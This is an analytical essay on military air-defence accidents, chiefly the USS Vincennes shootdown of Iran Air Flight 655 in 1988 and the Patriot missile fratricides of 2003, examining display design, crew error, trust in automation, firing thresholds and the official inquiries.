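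The Truman's deployment suggests that a fast pace of operations can weaken several safeguards at once. By the captain's account, the crew had been flying almost every day since 15 March, and investigators found that maintenance staff struggled to fit their work around operations. The pace also left less time for deck cleaning, rest and inspection. A calculation that treats these safeguards as independent would underestimate the risk. Combat does not excuse a missing washer, but commanders who keep up such a pace should expect more mistakes like it.

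The warning centres had a different advantage in peacetime, when staff had more reason to doubt an alarm. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that relations between the superpowers were fairly calm in November 1979, so staff were sceptical of the warning from the start. But staff who have learned to dismiss alarms may also dismiss a real one, and Hart and Goldwater worried that false data might arrive just before a real attack and leave the staff confused.

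Air-defence crews in combat face both dangers at once, and real attacks make a false identification more believable. On the night the Gettysburg shot down a Navy jet, other ships in its group had spent several hours defending themselves against missiles and drones.

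## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that fighters also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down with missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The Vincennes had Aegis, the US Navy's computerised combat system, which detects, tracks and helps engage air and missile threats. Aegis correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but members of the crew told their captain that a fighter was descending towards them. In the nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1980, by contrast, the displays were wrong and people corrected them by checking the sensors.

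### Seven minutes

The fullest account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. For the investigation, engineers used the ship's data tapes to recover the airliner's position, speed and height second by second, and to identify which buttons most of the operators had pressed. They could not recover what the captain and his two senior advisers had called up on their consoles.

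The gunboats had fired on the ship's helicopter that morning. With permission from headquarters, the Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery opened fire on them at 10:43 local time, and the Vincennes entered Iranian waters during the fight. At 10:50 a round jammed in one of its guns. To keep the other gun pointed at the boats, the ship turned hard at 30 knots, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre, the room where the captain directs a battle.

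Iran Air Flight 655 took off at 10:47 on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The first operator to examine it labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as local orders required for every aircraft coming from Iran. Three minutes later a colleague announced that it might be an F-14 fighter. From then on, the altitudes the crew reported or later remembered increasingly differed from those Aegis recorded.

| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | Height recorded by Aegis (feet) | What members of the crew reported or remembered |
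|---|---|---|---|
| 10:47 | 47 | 900 | Unknown, assumed enemy |
| 10:50 | 34 | 6,160 | Possible F-14 |
| 10:51 | 29 | 7,000 | F-14, though one officer suggested a commercial aircraft |
| 10:52 | 25 | 8,400 | One operator remembered 12,000 feet, then a descent |
| 10:53 | 15 | 11,000 | One operator remembered 7,700 feet |
| 10:54 | 10 | 12,950 | One operator remembered 7,800 feet |

In radio warnings, the ship's operators correctly told the pilot as he climbed that he was at 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. People in the room were therefore reading the true altitude aloud only a minute or two before the captain fired. The pilot never answered. Fogarty thought he was probably too busy with the climb and with two air traffic control centres to monitor the distress frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for, and some addressed an "Iranian fighter" or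 an "Iranian F-14".

The captain, Will Rogers, learned of a possible threat about three minutes and forty seconds before he decided to fire. He told headquarters that he would engage at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. At 20 miles he held fire, because his ship had detected no fighter radar. But an Iranian fighter could launch a Maverick missile from up to 13 miles, and the ship's defences became less effective once a target was within 10 miles. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:54:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner at 13,500 feet.

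The tapes show that the crew had seven minutes from first radar contact to the decision to fire. Ding's *Machine Failing* puts this at four minutes, which is closer to how long the captain knew of the threat. The engagement was semi-automatic throughout. One operator asked for a missile-guidance radar more than twenty times before a colleague, who kept choosing the wrong command, completed the authorisation.

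### How the airliner became an F-14

Aircraft reply to identification friend or foe (IFF) signals in several modes. Military aircraft use Mode II, while civil and military aircraft both use Mode III. The airliner sent only a Mode III reply, with the code 6760. But at about 10:50, the identification supervisor on the Vincennes also read a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s.

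Fogarty traced this reading to the way the supervisor's panel handled IFF replies. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the small area from which his panel accepted replies stayed over Bandar Abbas until he moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered, and its reply would have seemed to come from the airliner. The supervisor saw the reply only briefly and Aegis never attached it to the track, but the airliner was still called an F-14.

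This part of the accident closely resembles Perrow's idea of a system accident. A manual setting, unusual weather, and an airport shared by fighters and airliners combined to produce a false identity that nobody in the room could easily have traced. Once someone had noticed the setting, though, it was an obvious thing to redesign, and Fogarty recommended finding a way to make the panel follow the selected aircraft automatically.

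The remaining clues were ambiguous. The supervisor checked the airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes behind any scheduled departure. The airliner was a little over three miles from the centre of an airway 20 miles wide, and Rogers was used to seeing airliners keep to the middle. A large screen in front of the senior officers showed the whole airway as a single line. One officer, who could see the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and called out that it might be commercial. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard, and nobody pursued the suggestion.

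The frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, allows the kind of comparison that Perrow said investigators neglect. Its crew tracked the same aircraft, saw a Mode III reply and detected no fighter radar. Two of them thought the aircraft was carrying pilgrims to Mecca and remembered telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. The captain independently decided that the aircraft was no threat, partly because he doubted that an F-14 could attack ships, and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft. So a crew with similar equipment could reach the right answer in the time available. But the Sides was not in a gunfight and the airliner was not flying towards it, which made the harmless explanation much easier to accept. Its captain's judgement also did not help the Vincennes, which by then had tactical command of both ships.

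### Why the crew reported a descent

In the last half-minute before Rogers decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed air reports to the senior officers, began reporting that the aircraft was losing altitude. Three others supported him, but Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed the findings as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unclear whether they had reached that view independently. The internal circuit the coordinator used does not appear among those the ship was recording, so the only evidence of his reports is what people later remembered.

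#### Stress and expectation

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the witnesses' accounts differed from the tapes. Drawing on their advice, he suggested that the coordinator had unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit the attack he expected, a process they called "scenario fulfilment". The coordinator's behaviour supports this. He was certain he was watching an F-14, worried that the gunboats were distracting his superiors, repeated his warning whenever the circuit was free and was reportedly yelling by the end.

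But the two specialists arrived after the formal hearings had closed, and they reached their explanation largely by ruling out others. If the computer was right, stress can account for nearly any difference between its data and what the men reported. The explanation predicts that people under stress will see what they expect, but not which figures they will report.

Fogarty also suggested that the coordinator might have misread distance as height, or called out distances that listeners took for heights. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the findings, noted that the reported descent was 1,000 feet per mile. Anyone who took "eleven, ten, nine" miles for thousands of feet would have heard exactly that rate. The coordinator remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. Stress could well have caused such a mistake, but a clearer display might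 have prevented it.

#### The missing indicator

Aegis showed an aircraft's altitude as a number but did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. An operator had to remember or write down an earlier reading and compare it with the current one. Matt Jaffe, who worked for Aegis's developer, RCA, in the mid-1970s, had asked for an indicator of how fast altitude was changing. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such a system. In *Machine Failing*, he recalls screaming at his boss over the issue and daring his boss to fire him.

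Jaffe also writes that the Navy had little say in the design. RCA wrote a specification and sent it for review, and Navy representatives came back for one meeting of a few hours. Later tests were not demanding enough to expose the problem either. The GAO, reporting on interviews it had finished before the shootdown, criticised tests in which crews could work out roughly when and from where simulated attacks would come. Operators who already know that a target is hostile have little need to check its altitude.

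Jaffe's request for the indicator is the best evidence that someone had recognised the weakness in advance, but it comes from his own recollection many years later. The indicator would also have helped only someone who looked at it. The captain's air-warfare adviser had the correct height on the console in front of him and did not check it. The large screens that the senior officers shared could not show current height. Crowe recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on those screens, which would probably have helped more than another figure on an individual console.

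#### The reused track number

Rogers believed instead that his crew had confused two aircraft. In her master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) tested this by comparing the recorded data with the figures witnesses remembered. She concluded that the evidence supported Rogers and that stress had mattered less than Fogarty thought.

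Reuse of a track number could have caused the confusion. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474, while the Sides, which exchanged data with it over a radio link, used 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks to one aircraft and adopted 4131. About three minutes later, the British warship HMS Manchester joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, over the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the Vincennes who then looked up 4474 would have seen the wrong aircraft. According to *Machine Failing*, the strike aircraft was coming in to land on an American carrier, which would explain the reported descent.

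Some evidence on the tapes supports this. At 10:52 one operator selected 4474 for five seconds, and the distant aircraft was flying at 448 knots. When the Vincennes reported the engagement to headquarters, it gave the supposed fighter's speed as 445 knots, but Aegis had recorded the airliner at about 380. Neither stress nor a mix-up of distance and height easily explains the reported speed.

Fogarty rejected the idea of a track mix-up because no second aircraft had carried the number 4131, but the argument depends on the reuse of 4474. A better objection is that the coordinator remembered noticing the change of number while the airliner was still more than 30 miles away, long before he reported a descent. Dotterway also drew on interviews with Rogers, who had an obvious interest in the result, and on memories that were unreliable in other ways. Fogarty found that the air controllers' supervisor,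 who remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, was recalling its height about half a minute after the missiles hit it.

These explanations are compatible because they account for different errors. The IFF panel best explains the "F-14" label, confusion between distance and height fits the reported rate of descent, and the reused track number fits the speed. Expectation may explain why nobody checked any of these details.

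The changed track number and the missing height indicator also fit different theories of accidents. The track number became dangerous only when three ships' computers exchanged data in a particular order, and there is no clear sign that anyone had foreseen this. That makes it a good candidate for the kind of accident Perrow describes, although, as Ding argues, Aegis could have alerted operators whenever it changed a number. It is harder to call the missing height indicator unforeseen, because an engineer had argued for including one more than a decade earlier.

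### A team that trusted its experts

Rogers had reorganised his air-defence team for the Persian Gulf. He seated his best air-warfare officer beside him to judge the air picture and advise him. The post that would normally have coordinated the ship's own air defence went to a less experienced man, who had qualified only through on-the-job training, and in Fogarty's view it became largely a console operator's job. The adviser also had to report to headquarters by radio on both the air and surface battles, which left him less time to judge either. Crist thought the arrangement removed a second check on the operators' reports, though he did not think Rogers could have foreseen this.

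When the adviser heard reports that the aircraft was descending, he passed them on as fact. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable. Rogers relied on the adviser and did not normally read figures from his own console, because he believed the operators read them better than he did. His screen mainly showed the gunboats, and he was paying attention mainly to them.

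The Vincennes case poses a problem for the high reliability view, because the team followed some of its recommendations. The captain deferred to people he regarded as experts. According to Fogarty, the coordinator thought the man in the air-defence post was weak, so he took the lead himself. Researchers had praised carrier crews for deferring in this way to whoever best understood a problem. On the Vincennes, authority passed to the person who was most certain, and he was wrong. The team lacked the kind of cross-checking that carrier crews use for arresting-gear settings.

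Gene Rochlin, one of the carrier researchers, gave an organisational explanation in *Trapped in the Net* (1997). He argued that the main failure was the team's loss of a shared, accurate picture of the situation, which no single operator's slip can explain. The tapes partly support him. Many individuals, including those reading the radio warnings, had correct information, but the group never put it together. His account is less helpful in explaining why the picture was wrong in this particular way. The IFF panel and the height display are better evidence for that.

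Bode and Watts (2021) examine the shootdown, among other failures, in *Meaning-less Human Control*. They argue that automation has left air-defence crews with "minimal but impossibly complex roles", and that operators need to understand both the system and the situation and be able to question the machine. The Vincennes fits only part of this argument. Its crew understood the situation poorly, but they had plenty to do, and they went wrong by trusting one another over correct information from the machine, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias.

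Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported criticism of one officer, Commander Lustig, for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. According to the US Department of Defense, the defence secretary withdrew the one administrative censure that Crist had reported to him.

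Ding, who blames several military accidents on how armed forces buy software, counted more than 70 references to Rogers in the 153-page official report and nearly 20 to the operators' experience, but none to RCA. The count is a fair measure of what the investigators focused on, though it is weaker evidence of what caused the shootdown. It also understates their interest in design, since Fogarty and Crowe recommended changes to the height display and the IFF equipment without naming RCA, which had built them.

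### USS Stark and the threshold for firing

The senior officers disagreed about whether the crew's mistakes had affected the outcome. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis, and Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that the mistakes had mattered. He argued that even without the label "F-14", the aircraft would still have been an unidentified track that the crew assumed was hostile, flying towards the ship and ignoring warnings, and that it could have attacked even from its true altitude. If Crowe was right, better displays and calmer operators might not have saved the airliner, and the more important cause was how little evidence the Navy required before a captain could fire.

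That requirement had changed because of an earlier failure. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. As Dotterway recounts, the crew of an American radar aircraft had told the frigate's crew that the jet was in the area. The Stark's crew did not fire in self-defence. Afterwards the Navy revised its rules of engagement to make clear that captains need not wait for an attacker to shoot first, and told them that they had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships. Fogarty listed the Stark incident among the reasons for Rogers's decision.

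The new rules also worked as intended at least once. During fighting in April 1988, the cruiser USS Wainwright fired on an aircraft that ignored repeated warnings and kept approaching, and the target was an Iranian fighter. Less than three months later, Rogers saw much the same behaviour from an airliner.

An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose that 1,000 harmless aircraft and 10 attackers approach a ship over several months, and the crew gives each one a threat score. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 0 for harmless aircraft and 3 for attackers. The crew fires at any aircraft that scores above a chosen threshold.

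| Average score of attackers | Threshold for firing | Attackers missed | Harmless aircraft attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.6 | 22.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

If the crew lowers the threshold from 3 to 2, it stops about three more attackers but also attacks about 21 more harmless aircraft. No threshold avoids both kinds of mistake. In the last row, better sensors or displays have raised the attackers' average score to 4, making them easier to distinguish from harmless aircraft. The crew can then miss as few attackers as it did with the threshold at 2, while attacking no more harmless aircraft than it did with the threshold at 3.

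The right threshold for firing depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the chance that an aircraft is hostile, M the harm from failing to stop an attack, and F the harm from shooting down a harmless aircraft. Firing has the lower expected harm when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means p is greater than F / (F + M). A commander who considers the loss of his ship nine times as bad as the loss of an airliner would therefore fire at anything with more than a 10 percent chance of being hostile. Any rule for firing implies such a ratio, though few governments would want to publish theirs.

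The value of p also depends on how common attackers are. With the numbers in the first row, an aircraft that scores exactly 2 has about a 4 percent chance of being hostile. If attackers were ten times as common, the chance would be about 31 percent. Rogers had reason to think an attack was more likely than usual. Intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the American Independence Day weekend, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and Iranian fighters had flown during the fighting in April. But more than 1,000 commercial flights also crossed the Gulf each week, which made it less likely that any one aircraft was hostile.

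Rogers could therefore reasonably act on less evidence than he would have needed on a quiet day. But the calculation assumes that the threat score does not depend on what the crew expects. On the Vincennes, expectation seems to have both lowered the amount of evidence needed and affected how the crew interpreted it, as when the name "F-14" made it easier to believe that the aircraft was descending. The crew therefore probably counted the same warning twice.

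Crowe's defence of Rogers shows how low the threshold was. The Los Angeles Times reported that he told a news conference the captain never received clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. Under that standard an airliner must show that it is harmless, which it can hardly do if its pilot is not listening to the right frequency. Crist partly accepted this criticism by ordering a correction to the instruction that labelled all aircraft from Iran as assumed enemies.

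### Changes after the shootdown

Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement. The Navy would continue to accept their risk of mistaken shootdowns and try to make airliners easier to recognise. Some of his proposals needed no new technology. He suggested that airliners climb to at least 25,000 feet over land before crossing the Gulf, because a ship's crew was unlikely to regard an aircraft at that height as a threat. He also noted that American ships had too few civil-band radios to monitor the distress frequency and talk to air traffic controllers at the same time. With another radio, a crew could have asked Bandar Abbas what had just taken off, but they would still have had to decide whether to believe an Iranian answer while fighting Iranian boats.

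He also wanted crews to practise with airliners present. Under one proposal, some of the drones in live missile exercises would fly like commercial aircraft and send civil IFF codes while close to simulated enemies. This would correct a serious omission, because crews that train only against attackers get no practice in deciding not to fire.

Crist and Fogarty both asked for research on how people perform under stress in such ships. In 1990 the Navy set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme. Its researchers built an experimental display for a captain and tactical action officer that showed how a track's height had changed as it approached, so that nobody had to remember earlier readings. The display also set out the evidence for and against treating the track as hostile, to counter the habit of fitting new information to the first identification. The researchers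 also trained teams to pass on useful information before anyone asked for it and to review their own mistakes after each exercise.

These measures match the failures on the Vincennes well. In the invented example, they are meant to separate the scores of attackers and airliners without moving the threshold. But the researchers tested them in simulators, where crews do not die if they wrongly hold fire. Better displays and practice can reduce misread heights and unchecked reports, but a captain must still decide how much risk to accept when the evidence is unclear at ten miles. The measures also did not end such mistakes on Aegis cruisers, since the Gettysburg attacked two American jets in 2024.

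## The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft, 2003

On the Vincennes, the computer tracked the airliner correctly, but crew members misreported what it was doing. American Patriot crews made nearly the opposite mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they trusted computers that reported nonexistent missiles. Patriots destroyed a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew. Between those dates, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that he mistook for an enemy one.

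### How Patriot classifies a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a van where two people run engagements. A tactical director at battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. A battery needs the Air Force's permission to fire, except in self-defence.

The computer sorts tracks by type as well as by side. It compares an object's flight profile and other characteristics, including whether the object answers an IFF query, with stored criteria for aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, noted that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in the 2003 war. Crews defended against ballistic missiles and could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. A friendly aircraft was therefore fairly safe unless the computer classified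 it as a missile.

Hawley calls the software brittle because a track either meets its criteria or does not. A person might notice that the supposed missile is descending towards a friendly airfield, behind another friendly aircraft, and hesitate. But a crew can only question the computer's classification if they know how it is made, and few did. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (Douglas, 2003), an Army information paper written after the invasion, reported that soldiers knew very little about the data loaded into a Patriot at start-up or how those data affected the battle.

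When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. Hawley had worked on early studies that supported this advice, at least for engaging aircraft. From 1988 the Army upgraded the system to engage short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds. Hawley heard several anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. No friendly aircraft were shot down, and he thinks the mode's apparent success made the Army complacent about it.

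His other criticism, that automatic mode is all or nothing, mattered a great deal in practice. A commander might reasonably want the computer's speed against ballistic missiles but also a pause before the system fired. The Patriot had no such setting in 2003, so commanders improvised one after the first shootdown.

### The British Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of two aircraft returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in Greenwich time, so sources give both dates), a Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet, just after it had begun its descent. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

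The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. The track met all the classification criteria and the rules of engagement allowed self-defence, so they launched.

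The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, gives less than ten seconds, but he mentions the figure in passing and does not say which part of the engagement it covers. The British investigators had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from American witnesses, so their figure is probably more reliable. The difference matters for judging the crew because a minute is long enough to consult someone.

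The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the crew had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, with little attention to false alarms or to the weapons Iraq actually had. If the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, they could have lost their radar and perhaps their lives by waiting.

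#### Why nothing identified it as friendly

Coalition aircraft could identify themselves by an encrypted IFF reply, called Mode 4, or by a simpler unencrypted code, Mode 1. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, but the investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during its mission. They thought a power supply had most likely failed, and found that some power failures did not trigger the cockpit warning. The coalition had a procedure for aircraft without working IFF, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the fault.

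Mode 1 might still have saved the aircraft, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes. Part of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry suspected that this had made the codes harder to get. Without the missing equipment, the crew also knew little about what else was flying nearby. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the other Tornado's IFF was working. A crew that knew two aircraft were returning together would have been more likely to overrule the computer.

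These safeguards were therefore less independent than they looked. One shipment of equipment may have removed both the second identification code and the wider picture that could have made up for its loss. This fits Perrow's idea of interactive complexity well, as does the power failure that disabled the transponder without setting off the warning that should have revealed it.

Other weaknesses came from planning rather than bad luck. The criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world. In the inquiry's view, they should have covered only the known threat from Iraq. By Hawley's count of American engagements, the Tornado was the only target that US Patriots fired at as an anti-radiation missile during the war. The planners of the return route had also not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries and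 the likely arcs of their missiles.

The inquiry named eight contributory factors, five of them concerning the Patriot and its use. Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. US Central Command put more emphasis on the aircraft. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), American officials said that the transponder's failure had caused the misidentification, that the crew had followed existing rules, and that investigators had found no negligence. The two accounts agree on the facts, but a reader of the American one might conclude that Britain needed better transponders, while the British one also implies that the same crew, following the same rules, could shoot down another friendly aircraft.

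### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

A day or two later, the pilot of an American F-16 searching for Iraqi air defences found that a ground radar was tracking him. He fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar of an American Patriot battery. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) dates this to 24 March and FlightGlobal to 25 March.

StrategyPage also reported that the Patriot's crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic, which would explain why nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board's summary does not mention this, and StrategyPage is a weaker source than the official inquiries. If the report is right, the battery was in practice fully autonomous for a time, since nobody was at the console to stop a wrong shot.

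The pilot made much the same error as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. He had evidence of a threat, no sign that it was friendly, and a good reason to act fast. He needed to know where the friendly batteries were or have a way to recognise their radars, so better aircraft identification in the Patriot's van would not have helped him.

This incident probably explains why sources give different fratricide figures. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriots, of which nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18 percent. *Machine Failing* gives three incidents in 12, apparently by adding the F-16. The Defense Science Board also lists three fratricide incidents but makes clear that in one of them the aircraft fired on the battery. Two in 11 is the better measure of how often Patriot crews fired on friendly aircraft.

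### The F/A-18 and the remedy that backfired

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any Patriot fired, so they told batteries to put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode in case of a ballistic missile, but it could not launch anything until someone returned a launcher to ready.

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers at ready |
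|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Cannot fire | Fires only if a person authorises it |
| Automatic mode | Cannot fire | Fires unless a person stops it |

As the table shows, the two modes looked the same while the launchers were on standby, because neither could lead to a shot. The difference appeared only when someone gave the order to bring the launchers to ready. That order merely prepared the launchers in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode, with a hostile track already on the screen, it was effectively an order to fire.

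On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk when a Patriot computer reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, the Army command in charge of the Patriots reported that the many electronic systems on the battlefield had interfered with one another's radars and radios, and that this could have contributed to the shootdown.

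The tactical director at battalion headquarters saw the track and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, he wanted only to prepare for a possible engagement. He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. When the crews obeyed, the first available launcher fired.

The missile was a PAC-3, a newer type that destroys its target by hitting it directly. It uses its own radar seeker as it nears the target's expected position. There was no ballistic missile, but White's aircraft was there, and the PAC-3 hit it. Hawley does not believe the crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. Nobody had looked at White's aircraft on a display and judged it hostile.

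The official findings are more critical of the crews but less detailed. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report on the published summary, stated that two batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, which the summary did not name. Hawley maintains that the crews followed their training in both shootdowns, which may be true even if they also broke a written rule.

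This case is a clear example of Perrow's warning that safety devices can create new ways to fail. Commanders added the standby rule to prevent a repeat of the Tornado shootdown, and within eleven days it had helped to cause the shootdown of another friendly aircraft. Yet the interaction between the standby rule and automatic mode was simple once someone compared the two. A rehearsal in which the tactical director gave the order to a battery in automatic mode would probably have exposed it. The commanders had a good reason not to rehearse the change, because they were improvising in the middle of a war, but that is also a reason to be suspicious of changes made that way.

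### Hindsight and the proposed reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended that the tactical director receive a reprimand from a general for not terminating the engagement. The board thought he had enough evidence to do so after the missile left the launcher. Hawley called this an obvious example of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was once the outcome is known.

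His objection is strong, because an investigator who already knows that the track was false will notice the signs of it. The director had to pick out those signs while he believed that a ballistic missile was falling, and people on the ground might die if he aborted the interception of a real one. The Army could have tested its judgement of him by showing the same display to other tactical directors who did not know what had happened, and counting how many aborted the engagement. The reprimand would have been easier to justify if most of them did. A low count would have suggested that the board expected more of him than the Army's training had prepared directors to do.

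The director's earlier order is harder to defend. He could have checked at the time whether his own batteries were in automatic mode. But the Army had put him in a position where forgetting one setting changed the effect of an ordinary order. A reprimand would have made him more careful, but it would have left the next director in the same position.

White's family waited more than 20 months for the report. The pilot's father, Dennis White, a combat pilot in Vietnam, said he did not want anyone punished and did not hold the soldiers responsible (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

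### How rare a mistake would have to be

The Defense Science Board gave a statistical reason to expect accidents of this kind. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the 30 days of the war, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile, although its figures give nearly 4,600. It also counted about 60 Patriot batteries, 22 of them allied. It concluded that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very low error rate might lead to fratricide.

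If each of the 60 batteries had seen every flight once, there would have been 2.46 million observations. That figure includes many flights that were out of range, since the batteries were spread across several countries, but it leaves out repeat observations, which a battery could make as an aircraft moved. The table therefore applies the formula from the first section, 1 − (1 − p)^n, to several values of n, where n is the number of observations and p is the chance of a mistaken shot at each one.

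| How the observations are counted | n | Chance of at least one mistaken shot if p is one in a million | Error rate that would produce two shootdowns on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each flight once | 41,000 | 4% | 1 in 20,500 |
| A tenth of all pairs of flight and battery | 246,000 | 22% | 1 in 123,000 |
| Every battery sees every flight | 2,460,000 | 91% | 1 in 1.23 million |

With an error rate of one in a million, an accident is very likely by the Board's count but unlikely if each flight is counted only once. Keeping the chance of any mistaken shot below 5 percent by the Board's count would require an error rate of about one in 48 million. Engineers would need about 144 million trials without a mistake to demonstrate that rate with the usual 95 percent confidence.

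The calculation also shows how a computer can be nearly always right and still be dangerous to trust. A computer that detected every real missile and mistook one friendly flight in 20,500 for a missile would classify 99.995 percent of friendly flights correctly. Over 41,000 flights it would make two mistakes, but because there were only nine real missiles, two of its 11 missile warnings would be false. A crew that judged the computer by its record on friendly flights would trust its missile warnings far too much.

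But the formula assumes a constant p and independent observations, and neither assumption held in Iraq. A Tornado with a dead transponder would not answer any battery that queried it, so its risk was far above average for the whole flight. The F/A-18 shootdown began with the computer reporting a missile that did not exist, rather than with a misread aircraft. Most of the danger was probably concentrated in a few situations, such as when an aircraft that did not reply to queries descended towards a radar, or when batteries were close enough to interfere with one another.

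That makes the outlook better than the table indicates, because commanders can look for those situations and deal with them. The Board recommended safe return corridors, which would reduce n by keeping friendly aircraft away from the batteries most likely to misidentify them. It also recommended repairing Mode IV, the encrypted IFF system, which would reduce p.

### What people knew before the war

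The Board wrote that Mode IV IFF had performed very poorly and that this was "not exactly a surprise", because many training exercises had shown the same thing. Its members were puzzled that the problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly.

Repairing the general defect might not have saved Tornado ZG710, whose fault was probably in its own power supply. But knowing about the defect should have led crews to give less weight to a missing reply. If one friendly flight in a hundred had failed to reply, about 410 would have done so during the war. At that rate, a missing reply would have been weak evidence of an enemy, yet it was part of the case for firing at the Tornado.

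Hawley found that the Army had also seen Patriot misclassify tracks in a series of operational tests before the war. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. Users still believed that the computer would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors but never tested whether they could.

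In 1992, after reviewing research on people and automation, Hawley concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept relying on automatic mode. He argued the point with system and training developers, failed to persuade them, and wrote an unpublished paper. Twelve years later, a warrant officer from the Army's investigation told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq.

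This is Hawley's own recollection, and he published the paper only in 2005, after the shootdowns. He says that specialists can predict the kinds of error people will make, but are very weak at predicting how many errors there will be and when. A general warning that crews would trust the computer too much predicts only a kind of error, so the commanders of 2003 could not have learned from it that their standby order was dangerous.

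Hawley, himself a human-factors specialist, reviewed about 20 years of the Army's human-factors assessments of Patriot and found no discussion of whether operators could effectively supervise the automated system. The assessments concentrated on controls, displays and symbols. When tests revealed human errors, people usually dismissed them as isolated training problems to correct later, and most were never corrected. The assessments also did not mention the Vincennes or Three Mile Island, though specialists had discussed both at length. This admission is more damaging than his criticism of the Army because human-factors specialists were responsible for noticing such problems.

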